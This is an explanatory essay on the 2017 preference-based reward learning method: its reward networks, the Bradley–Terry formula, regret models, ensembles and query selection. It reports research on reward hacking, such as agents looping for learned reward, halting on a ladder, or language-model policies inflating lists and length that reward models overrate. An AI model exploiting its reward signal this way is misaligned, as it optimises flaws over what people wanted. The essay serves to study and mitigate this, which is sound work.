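The Atari model was larger because it started from images. Its input, like the policy's, was a stack of four successive frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. Using several frames made motion visible, such as the direction a ball was moving. The images passed through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture to pick out local patterns. Each layer had 16 filters, with sizes of 7 × 7, 5 × 5, 3 × 3 and 3 × 3 in the successive layers. A layer of 64 units then combined the results into one number, the reward. Unlike the robot model, the Atari model did not take the action as an input.

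By a rough count, this network has at least 60,000 adjustable weights, while an Atari run with human answers used 5,500 comparisons. A network of that size can memorise its training data instead of learning what makes a clip good. To guard against this, the method held back 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons and checked the predictions against them. It also penalised large weights, tuning the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. The Atari model added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale. The method trained several networks in this way and averaged their outputs.

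Comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine the zero point of the averaged reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every time step raises both clips' totals by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to an average of zero. They also set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, which let them keep the settings that worked with the true reward.

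In some tasks, the zero point of the reward changes what the agent should do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to get there quickly. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, every comparison comes out the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because the changes that removed clues about the task also prevented the agent from gaining or losing reward by ending an attempt early. Knox and colleagues suspect that the 2017 researchers and others fixed the length of attempts partly because of this weakness in the formula.

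### Training the policy

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari to train the policy on these rewards. In A2C, one output of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. The Atari agents played 16 copies of the game in parallel and updated the policy every five steps, for 50 million steps in all.

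A2C and TRPO are both policy gradient methods, meaning that they adjust the policy directly. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses them because the learned reward keeps changing as new answers arrive, and earlier work on imitation learning had used such methods successfully with a changing reward. The only usual setting changed was TRPO's small bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied, which was increased. TRPO relies on small policy updates to keep the agent exploring, and these may not be enough when the reward shifts.

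The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm was not essential. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) learned rewards for Atari games with a very different algorithm and had comparable success.

### Where the parts came from

The formula is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a positive strength, and the chance that it beats another item is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting a clip's strength to exp(R) gives the 2017 formula. Later in the 1950s, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce extended the idea to choices among any number of options. Christiano and colleagues credited all four.

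Modeling choices this way was not new to preference-based reinforcement learning either. Wirth and colleagues had already used the logistic curve in their 2016 method. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a family of models in which each option has a true utility that people perceive with some random error. If the error follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which Wilson and colleagues used for clips in 2012. The two models produce curves of nearly the same shape.

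Neural networks had also learned from pairs before 2017. In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro used what he called comparison training to teach a backgammon network to score the position after an expert's move above the positions after moves the expert had passed over. RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2005, is closer to the 2017 method. It is a neural network that scores search results, and its training puts the difference between two scores through the logistic curve and minimises the cross-entropy loss, with a target of one half for ties. For clips that are one time step long, and without the 10% correction, the 2017 loss is the RankNet loss. The 2017 version adds the sum over time steps. Christiano and colleagues cite neither Tesauro nor RankNet, though they never presented the loss as their own invention.

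Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had already used deep networks to represent rewards. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues trained such networks in 2015. In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Chelsea Finn and colleagues learned a neural-network cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, from human demonstrations of tasks on a real robot, while also training the robot's policy. The 2017 paper cites Finn's work as part of a "recent trend of scaling reward learning methods to large deep learning systems".

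The method was still new in combining a deep reward model, clips made of raw game images, and comparisons between clips that begin in different situations. Unlike the clips of Wilson and colleagues, those of 2017 "almost never start from the same state", as Christiano and colleagues note in the published version. One clip may show a clumsy player in an easy position while the other shows a skilful player in a hopeless one. The instruction sheet for Atari told people to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. It was useful to find that this worked, and some methods still can't do it. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) lists methods from 2024 and 2026 that learn from clips but require both to start from the same state.

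The robot tasks did not need a deep network to learn the reward, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The true rewards of these tasks are all polynomials of degree two at most, so for those tasks alone they "could take a simpler approach to learning the reward function". A weighted sum of the robot's measurements and their products would have been enough, and researchers had been fitting weighted sums to comparisons since 2011. Christiano and colleagues justified the network by pointing to behaviours without such a simple reward, such as the backflip, but the reward that OpenAI wrote by hand for the backflip also just multiplied and added a few measurements. The Atari games are a better justification, because no short formula over 28,000 pixel values can determine whether a ball has broken a block. None of the earlier preference-based methods had attempted anything comparable.

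### Comparisons or scores?

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score each one, mainly because people gave comparisons more consistently than scores, especially for the robots and for behaviours such as the backflip. They also used synthetic labels to test whether this choice affected learning. In one condition, a program compared the clips as usual. In the other, it supplied each clip's true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict this number by minimising the squared error.

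Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, even though a pair of scores contains more information, including which clip is better. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes this to rewards varying widely in scale, which makes scores hard to predict. Suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and −200. If the model predicts −180 for the last clip, the squared error is 400, even though the prediction correctly places that clip far below the others. Swapping the first two clips, by predicting 2 and 1, adds only 2 to the error. Training therefore concentrates on the bad clip, although the agent most needs to tell the good ones apart. Comparisons avoid this problem because the exact size of a large gap hardly affects the loss.

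On Atari, the two kinds of label gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was better overall. The Atari rewards were clipped to lie between −1 and 1, which removed the problem of scale because the model effectively had to predict only whether something good or bad happened. Clipping was not suitable for the robots because the relative size of rewards matters in those tasks.

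The experiment supports comparisons over only one way of using scores. A different loss, or scores on a compressed scale, might have worked as well as comparisons on the robot tasks. The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for comparisons, that people find them easier than scores, because its scores came from a program and were perfectly consistent. The paper bases that argument on its authors' experience and reports no measurements to support it.

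### Do people judge reward or value?

The formula assumes that people tend to prefer the clip that contains more reward. An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people instead respond to "value, or something like it". In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. In Breakout, moving the paddle under a falling ball earns no points but prevents a loss a moment later, so a person who prefers a clip for that reason is judging value.

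To prevent this, the instruction sheets told people to decide only on what they saw happen in the clip, but that did not entirely work. In the driving game Enduro, where the aim is to pass other cars, people tended to reward any progress towards passing one. Researchers call such extra reward for steps in the right direction "shaping". It helped the agent, which would otherwise have had to pass a car by luck before it learned anything. The agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score.

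The reviewer thought shaping might also explain why the robots did slightly better on average with 1,400 synthetic labels than with the true reward. Another reviewer found this result "highly unexpected", since the labels contain less information than the rewards they come from, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is positive for behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. In the published version, they added that changes in the scale of rewards or the bonus for varied choices could also be responsible.

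Judgements of value cannot explain the shaping here, because the program that compared the clips used only the reward inside each one. But shaping can also arise from the clips themselves. A robot clip has 15 to 60 time steps, and a comparison does not show which steps earned the reward, so the steps leading up to it may receive some of the credit. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

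#### A test with people

Knox and colleagues tested the assumption directly in 2022. Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the total reward in the clip and V is the value of a situation for an agent that acts perfectly from then on. Take an agent that is five steps from a goal and pays 1 for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. R is −2 in both, so under the 2017 formula people should be evenly split. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of reward, the same logistic curve predicts that 98% of people choose the first clip, which is surely nearer the truth.

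The experiment used a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Participants recruited online learned the rules and practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well the summed reward and regret models predicted these preferences. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

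Regret is the better model, but both leave much unexplained. Their losses correspond to a typical probability for the actual answer of about 54% under summed reward and 57% under regret. A separate test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in reward. Preferences still varied with how much the van's situation had improved, which summed reward cannot explain.

When Knox and colleagues trained policies on these preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal driving if they had enough data. With fewer preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. Even this comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences only to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random. However, the participants knew the exact value of everything on a small map. The 2017 raters watched a second or two of an arcade game,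 and it is unclear how well anyone can estimate the best possible play from that.

This also affects how to interpret the synthetic labels of 2017, which followed summed reward exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids simulating people this way because such labels do not match how people judge clips. It compares whole trajectories instead.

#### Why the method worked anyway

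Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of reward. The optimal advantage is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed, so the best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one.

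An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward provably has the same best policies as under the true reward. It also learns faster, because every mistake lowers its reward immediately instead of many steps later. Mistaking the advantage for the reward therefore does little harm and even acts as reward shaping, which may explain why the 2017 formula has worked so well in practice.

But the learned advantage is never exact. If errors make its largest value in some situations positive instead of zero, the agent may be able to collect reward for ever by going round in a loop. If errors make that value negative, the agent may rush to end the attempt. Treating the learned function as a reward and simply choosing the action with the highest advantage performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the total reward from the best available loop predicted which approach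 did better. The proof is reassuring in principle, but in tasks that can end, Knox and colleagues still found an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) models people as judging a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the situation it ends in. A reward model fitted with the 2017 formula can then learn to reward valuable situations as if they were goals in themselves.

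Numbers make their three-state example easier to follow. An agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0, for 100 steps on average. It then reaches an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, and from there a goal, with a reward of 100, before it has to wait again. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. A full round then earns 105 in learned reward, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent will therefore stay there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

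Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent in the 2018 experiments climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed there. This fits other evidence that people look ahead. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. But they found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when no new comparisons were being collected.

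The two results differ partly because they concern different reward models. The reassuring proof is about a reward for taking an action in a given situation, which can favour progress over standing still, whereas the counterexample's reward for being in a situation cannot. In the 2017 paper, the robot reward model received the action, while the Atari model received only the last four frames, although these do show some movement. Marklund and colleagues also overstate the 2017 paper when they cite it as having observed learned rewards that express value, since Christiano and colleagues qualified this with a "perhaps".

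#### Changing the model, or the question

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for summed reward. Regret requires people to know what perfect behaviour looks like, and Assmus and colleagues object that people often do not. In their own model, people add up the reward in the clip and then estimate, with some error, how well the agent they are watching would do from there. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models and holds that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead. According to Assmus and colleagues, most of the literature still assumes summed reward.

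Another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get participants to judge by either summed reward or regret. Showing participants the calculated quantity worked well for both, and so did training them. But in a follow-up experiment where trained participants faced a new task, the training no longer worked for one of the two preference models, perhaps because it was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only for some models and settings.

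The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip was an early attempt to get people to answer the way the formula assumed. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" did not test whether the instruction changed anyone's answers.

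## What did the ensemble of reward models add?

The 2017 agents were trained on a reward that averaged the outputs of an ensemble, normally of three networks with the same design. Christiano and colleagues also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people, favoring pairs where the networks disagreed about which clip a person would prefer.

### Three models from one set of answers

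Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues trained each one on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement. With 700 comparisons stored, each network's sample also has 700 entries, but some comparisons appear two or three times and others not at all. The chance that a sample misses a given comparison is (1 − 1/700)⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so each network typically learns from about 443 different comparisons. Statisticians call this procedure bootstrap aggregating, or bagging.

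As the number of comparisons grows, the share that each network's sample misses approaches 1/e, the same fraction the method held back to check that network for overfitting. The held-back comparisons were therefore probably the ones the network's sample had missed, although Christiano and colleagues do not say so. If so, the check wasted few human answers, because the chance that all three samples miss a given comparison is only about 5%.

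The method also normalised each network's output separately before averaging, because networks can rank clips in the same order but use different scales. If one network's rewards ranged from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, the first would almost entirely determine a plain average.

How much the average helps depends on how similar the networks' errors are. If each network has errors of typical size s, and the correlation between any two networks' errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of three is

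s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If the errors of three reward models each have standard deviation s and are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.58s. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.93s, a reduction that hardly justifies training two more networks.

### Sending the disputed pairs to people

The agent produced far more clips than people could compare. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, at random from the agent's trajectories. Each reward model in the ensemble predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in each pair. The system kept the 10% of pairs for which these predictions had the highest variance.

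Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair. The mean is 0.5, and the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3, or 0.107. For another pair they give 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65, and the variance is only 0.002. The system sends the first pair to a person. Whatever the person answers, at least one network's confident prediction will be wrong, so the answer will change that network considerably.

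If all three networks predict 0.5, the variance between them is zero, even though the answer is as hard to predict as possible. This is deliberate, because disagreement between networks is supposed to pick out only the uncertainty that an answer can reduce. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the answers themselves. When two clips are nearly identical, people choose between them more or less at random, and more answers will not make the choice predictable. A rule that selected pairs with predictions near 0.5 would waste questions on such clips.

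### Earlier committees

The idea of asking where models disagree dates from 1992, when H. S. Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky published "query by committee". In this method, a learner keeps several models and requests labels for the examples they disagree on. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues adapted it to behaviour as "query by disagreement", which showed the expert clips from two policies only if the clips differed enough. If no starting state produced such a pair after a set number of attempts, the system used the pair that differed most.

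Wilson and colleagues also looked at why random questions did so badly on some of their tasks, such as the mountain car. Many different policies produced almost the same behaviour, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and later questions often resembled earlier ones.

The 2017 committee consisted of reward models that disagreed about how the person would answer, rather than policies that would act differently, as in 2012. Christiano and colleagues describe their rule as similar to one in *Active Reward Learning*, a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues, because both choose questions by the uncertainty in the estimated reward. Akrour and colleagues in 2014 and Wirth and colleagues in 2016 had also represented that uncertainty, as a posterior over the weights of a utility function.

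A posterior gives the plausibility of every set of weights, while an ensemble of three networks gives only three guesses, counted equally. With a posterior, a system can also estimate how much an answer would improve the final behaviour, as APRIL did in 2012 with its expected utility of selection. The variance across an ensemble doesn't measure this. The networks can disagree as much about two clips of an agent flailing in a position it will soon learn to avoid as about two clips of a critical moment, but an answer about the flailing is much less useful. Christiano and colleagues called their rule "a crude approximation" and wrote that the expected value of the information would ideally determine the choice, which they left to future work.

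The crude version was practical for deep networks. Wirth and colleagues' posterior sampling had been slow with a few hundred features, and the Atari reward model was far larger. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) point out in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that Wilson and colleagues' posterior depends on the Euclidean distance between trajectories, which restricts the method to problems with few dimensions. Distances between raw Atari images would mean little, since moving a small ball changes only a few pixels. An ensemble needs only three rounds of ordinary training and no new mathematics. However, it takes about three times as much computation for the reward model, and it cannot reveal an error that all three networks share.

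### What the 2017 ablations can separate

Two of the ablations in the 2017 paper concern the ensemble. They differ from the full method as follows:

| Condition | Source of the reward | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Average of three networks | By disagreement |
| "Random queries" | Average of three networks | At random |
| "No ensemble" | One network | At random |

The full method chose questions by how much the networks' predictions varied, so replacing the ensemble with a single network also removed the rule for choosing questions. If "no ensemble" does worse than the full method, either change could be responsible. Comparing "no ensemble" with "random queries" isolates the effect of averaging, and comparing "random queries" with the full method isolates the effect of how the questions were chosen.

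Each condition used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Christiano and colleagues averaged the robot results over five runs and the Atari results over three. They published learning curves without a table of final scores or any significance tests, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that choosing questions by disagreement "actually impairs performance" on some tasks. Gleave and Irving summarise the same experiments as showing an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks, which would be about 11 of the 15. If the choice of questions made no difference and each task were a coin toss, disagreement would come out ahead on 11 or more tasks about 6% of the time. This suggests a real but unreliable benefit.

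"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" lists the ensemble among several modifications that helped in early experiments, but its discussion of the ablations doesn't mention what averaging the models' predictions contributed.

The experiments also don't show why choosing pairs by disagreement sometimes did harm. The disputed pairs may overrepresent unusual moments, so that the reward model learns too little about the ordinary situations in which the agent spends most of its time. Or three networks may be too few to estimate a variance well. Human confusion over strange clips can't be the reason, because a program gave the answers. Disagreement is best suited to avoiding pairs whose answers are random, but the program's answers always followed the true reward, so there was no randomness to avoid.

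### Does asking about disagreements help?

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the first follow-up, dropped the ensemble in 2018. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues kept the design of the Atari reward model but trained only one copy and chose clips at random, explaining that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed down the reward model updates". They gave no figures for this comparison, and they had also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm. Still, three of the 2017 authors worked on the follow-up and had no obvious reason to discard a component that was working.

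Disagreement did better in a more detailed test. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated teachers with various human failings, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time or giving more weight to the end of a clip. They compared six ways of choosing questions on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, with ten runs for each and a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 questions. They trained the robot with PEBBLE, a more efficient successor to the 2017 method, using three reward models.

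Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed led to better walking than choosing pairs at random. The teacher that could declare a tie did so more often on pairs chosen by disagreement, but the robot still learned more from them than from random pairs. Choosing pairs that covered a wide range of situations was no better than random choice and took longer.

But the same experiment weakens the case for an ensemble. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs about which a single model was least certain, meaning those with predictions closest to one half, and this worked well too. On that task, at least, the benefit came from asking about uncertain pairs, which a single model could find.

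#### A negative result with language models

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The learner could see only 4,096 of the human answers. To choose each one, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the most useful by one of several rules, including variance across the ensemble and the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Over five runs, no rule did significantly better than picking at random.

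The researchers then checked how well the ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors. People's answers are partly random, so they replaced the human judges with a model trained on all the human data, whose exact probabilities they knew. They ranked the comparisons once by how much the ensemble disagreed and once by how wrong its predictions were. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in its errors.

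Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with only the final layer initialized at random, and was then trained on a different sample of the comparisons. This resampling made no significant difference. The 2017 networks did not share a pretrained model, so this explanation does not apply to them. It also cannot explain the disappointing 2018 Atari result.

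The quality of the random questions may matter more, as it did in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. Gleave and Irving suggest random choice may be hard to beat on summaries. Their learner could also only select from existing pairs, so they may have underestimated the gain from composing new ones.

### Can an ensemble stop an agent exploiting its reward?

An ensemble might also limit reward hacking if its members overrate different kinds of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues did not test this, but it later became the main reason for using ensembles of reward models in language-model training.

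*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining five reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three models each score a decent answer at 0.8, but score an off-topic answer at 3, 0 and 0 because one model has a flaw. The off-topic answer wins under averaging, with a mean of 1. The decent answer wins under the two cautious rules, because the off-topic answer's lowest score is 0 and its mean minus half the variance is also 0.

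In the experiments, a much larger reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the final answers in place of people. Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised against the ensemble in two ways.

The simpler way was to generate up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. With noisy labels, all three rules beat a single reward model by up to about 75%. But as the number of candidates grew, the quality of the selected answers eventually began to fall under the mean, the 2017 rule, though not under the cautious rules.

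With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced exploitation but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. When the policy trained on the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold, a sign that the policy was moving towards answers that only some of the models overrated. When the reward included a penalty for variance, the variance grew only about 20%.

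These ensembles also differed from the 2017 ones in size and training. Ensembles of four or five did noticeably better than ensembles of three. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data and varied only the random seed, because members trained on less data performed worse.

#### Errors that every member shares

None of these rules can help if all the models score the off-topic answer at 3. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models do share errors like this in practice. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared one.

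The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged once a policy had optimised against one of them. In one test, the system generated many summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model then compared that summary with one from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose models shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five models pretrained separately. Even the separately pretrained ensemble improved on the single model by less than five percentage points.

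Some flaws survived in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All members rewarded these traits, so their scores did not disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

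They also found little difference between the rules for combining scores, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for cautious rules, but they had used artificial labels with random errors added. Random errors affect each model differently, so cautious rules can filter them out. However, when people slightly but consistently prefer longer summaries, every model learns that preference.

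#### Cheaper ensembles and more cautious rewards

Recent research has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three complete reward models with a single model that had three output layers, and found similar performance. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save computation, such as averaging the parameters of several models into one. These designs save computation by sharing most of the network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing makes the models more likely to make the same errors.

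Others have worked on the rule for combining scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the earlier rules from one formula,

cautious reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score, and an approximation between these extremes gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the off-topic answer with scores of 3, 0 and 0, β = 1 gives 0.38, which is below the decent answer's 0.8. If all three scores are 3, the formula gives 3 for every β.

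*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever the ensemble's members disagree or human ratings vary widely. The rating data could help when the models all agree on a judgement that raters dispute, but not when the raters share a bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still lists failures common to every member as a limit of ensembles.

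The 2017 method calculated the same kind of disagreement but used it only to choose questions. The agent's reward was the plain mean of the networks' predictions, even for behaviour on which they disagreed widely. This was more reasonable in 2017 than it would be in most of the later experiments, because people were still answering questions during training and their answers could resolve the disagreement. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels in advance, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when new answers keep arriving.

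The ensemble was a sensible adaptation of query by committee to deep reward models, but a minor part of what was new in 2017. Its clearest measured benefit was in choosing which questions to ask people, which helped on most tasks but hurt on others. A year later, a comparable system learned Atari games without an ensemble.

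## What did asynchronous training and continuing feedback add?

Christiano and colleagues gave the ensemble and asynchronous training as two examples of how their training procedure differed from the Paris group's. In asynchronous training, the agent acts, people compare clips and the reward model learns from the answers all at the same time, without waiting for one another. Online feedback is a separate feature, in which people keep comparing clips of the agent's current behaviour throughout training. If an agent stops every hour so that a person can judge its latest attempts, the feedback is online but the training is not asynchronous. The 2017 method had both features, but the paper has an ablation only for online feedback.

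### Acting, labelling and fitting at the same time

Trajectories go from the agent to the labelling process, people's answers go from there to the fitting process, and the reward model's new weights go back to the agent.

These processes run at very different speeds. An Atari agent took 50 million steps in about a day, or nearly 600 per second, while a contractor needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, enough time for the agent to take around 2,300 steps. If the agent had paused for each of 5,500 answers, the run would have taken about six hours longer, even with someone always at the screen. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, so an agent that waited for them would also have been idle between shifts.

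Some earlier methods depended even more on people. In two that Christiano and colleagues describe, by Patrick Pilarski and colleagues in 2011 and James MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, the agent learned only during attempts that a human trainer was giving feedback on. At the 15 steps per second of the Atari clips, 50 million steps are more than 900 hours of play. With the reward model, people don't have to supervise all of it. Asynchrony only removes the remaining pauses, so it saves calendar time and computer time rather than human effort.

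Asynchronous training also makes the agent's progress depend on when people label clips. If the contractors take a three-hour break, the agent takes about six million steps while the reward model receives no new answers. If someone then answers several hundred questions in a row, most of the clips show the agent at a single stage of its training. Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labelling was one reason why human answers sometimes worked less well than synthetic labels on Atari. They also attributed the irregular progress of one simulated robot, the hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. Contractors sometimes had to wait too, because the server occasionally ran out of clips. Their instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page.

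A program supplied the synthetic labels immediately, so most of the paper's controlled experiments, including every ablation, ran without the delays that asynchrony was meant to handle.

#### The policy algorithm was synchronous

The reward model was fitted asynchronously, alongside the agent's training. This can be confused with asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which several copies of the agent play separate games and each updates a shared network whenever it has finished a few steps. The 2017 Atari agents used A2C, the synchronous form, in which each update waits until all the copies have finished their steps. Christiano and colleagues use both names, but their appendix specifies the synchronous form.

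*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "asynchronous" in yet another sense. It refers to language-model training in which some processors generate text while others train the model on slightly older text, with a fixed reward model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this separation of generation from training as increasingly central to large-scale training.

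### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same behaviour earns the same reward throughout training, but in the 2017 method its reward could change, even from positive to negative. The clips that the reward model had to score also changed as the agent improved. Christiano and colleagues used several techniques to keep the agent and the reward model from degrading each other's training.

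The first comparisons came from an agent with random weights, before any reinforcement learning. Atari used 500 of these comparisons, and the robot tasks used 175 out of a total of 700, or a quarter. On Atari, the reward model then trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, before the agent began to learn. Christiano and colleagues did this to reduce the chance that the agent would "irreversibly" learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

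An untrained reward network produces more or less arbitrary rewards. Because the method rescales rewards to a fixed spread, these would influence the agent as strongly as meaningful ones. The agent might then learn to sit in a corner. If it stopped doing anything else, people could not correct it by comparing its clips, because none would show a better alternative.

The larger entropy bonus on the robot tasks, which rewards varied choices, was meant to help with the same problem later in training. An agent that still tries different actions can discover that the reward model has started to favour one of them. Christiano and colleagues set the bonus's weight to 0.01 on every robot task except the swimmer, where it was 0.001. The weight was also 0.01 on Atari, but that was already the standard setting.

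#### The label schedule

After the initial comparisons, the system asked fewer and fewer questions as training went on. On Atari, the rate after T million frames was roughly proportional to

5 / (T + 5)

so it fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a quarter after 15 million. The system lowered the rate in stages, once every 5 million frames. The table shows what this means for the 5,000 comparisons that remain after the first 500, assuming that the rate is constant within each stage and that frames are the agent's steps, as they are in the 2018 follow-up's version of the formula.

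| Steps so far | Rate relative to the start | Comparisons in the next 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1,710 |
| 5 million | 1/2 | about 850 |
| 10 million | 1/3 | about 570 |
| 15 million | 1/4 | about 430 |
| 45 million | 1/10 | about 170 |

About half of the 5,000 comparisons arrive in the first fifth of training. Christiano and colleagues said this schedule balanced having a good reward model early against being able to adapt it when the agent reaches new situations. They could follow the schedule only approximately with human raters.

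Christiano and colleagues did not separately test their schedule, which asked questions less often as training went on. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues later compared falling, constant and rising rates, using the same total number of questions. The falling schedule asked twice as many questions in the first session as the constant one, and the rising schedule asked half as many. Over ten runs per task, neither had a large advantage over the constant rate in most environments. Lee and colleagues' agents had already practised varied behaviour before the first question, so early answers may have mattered less than they did in 2017, when agents started out acting at random.

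#### The buffer

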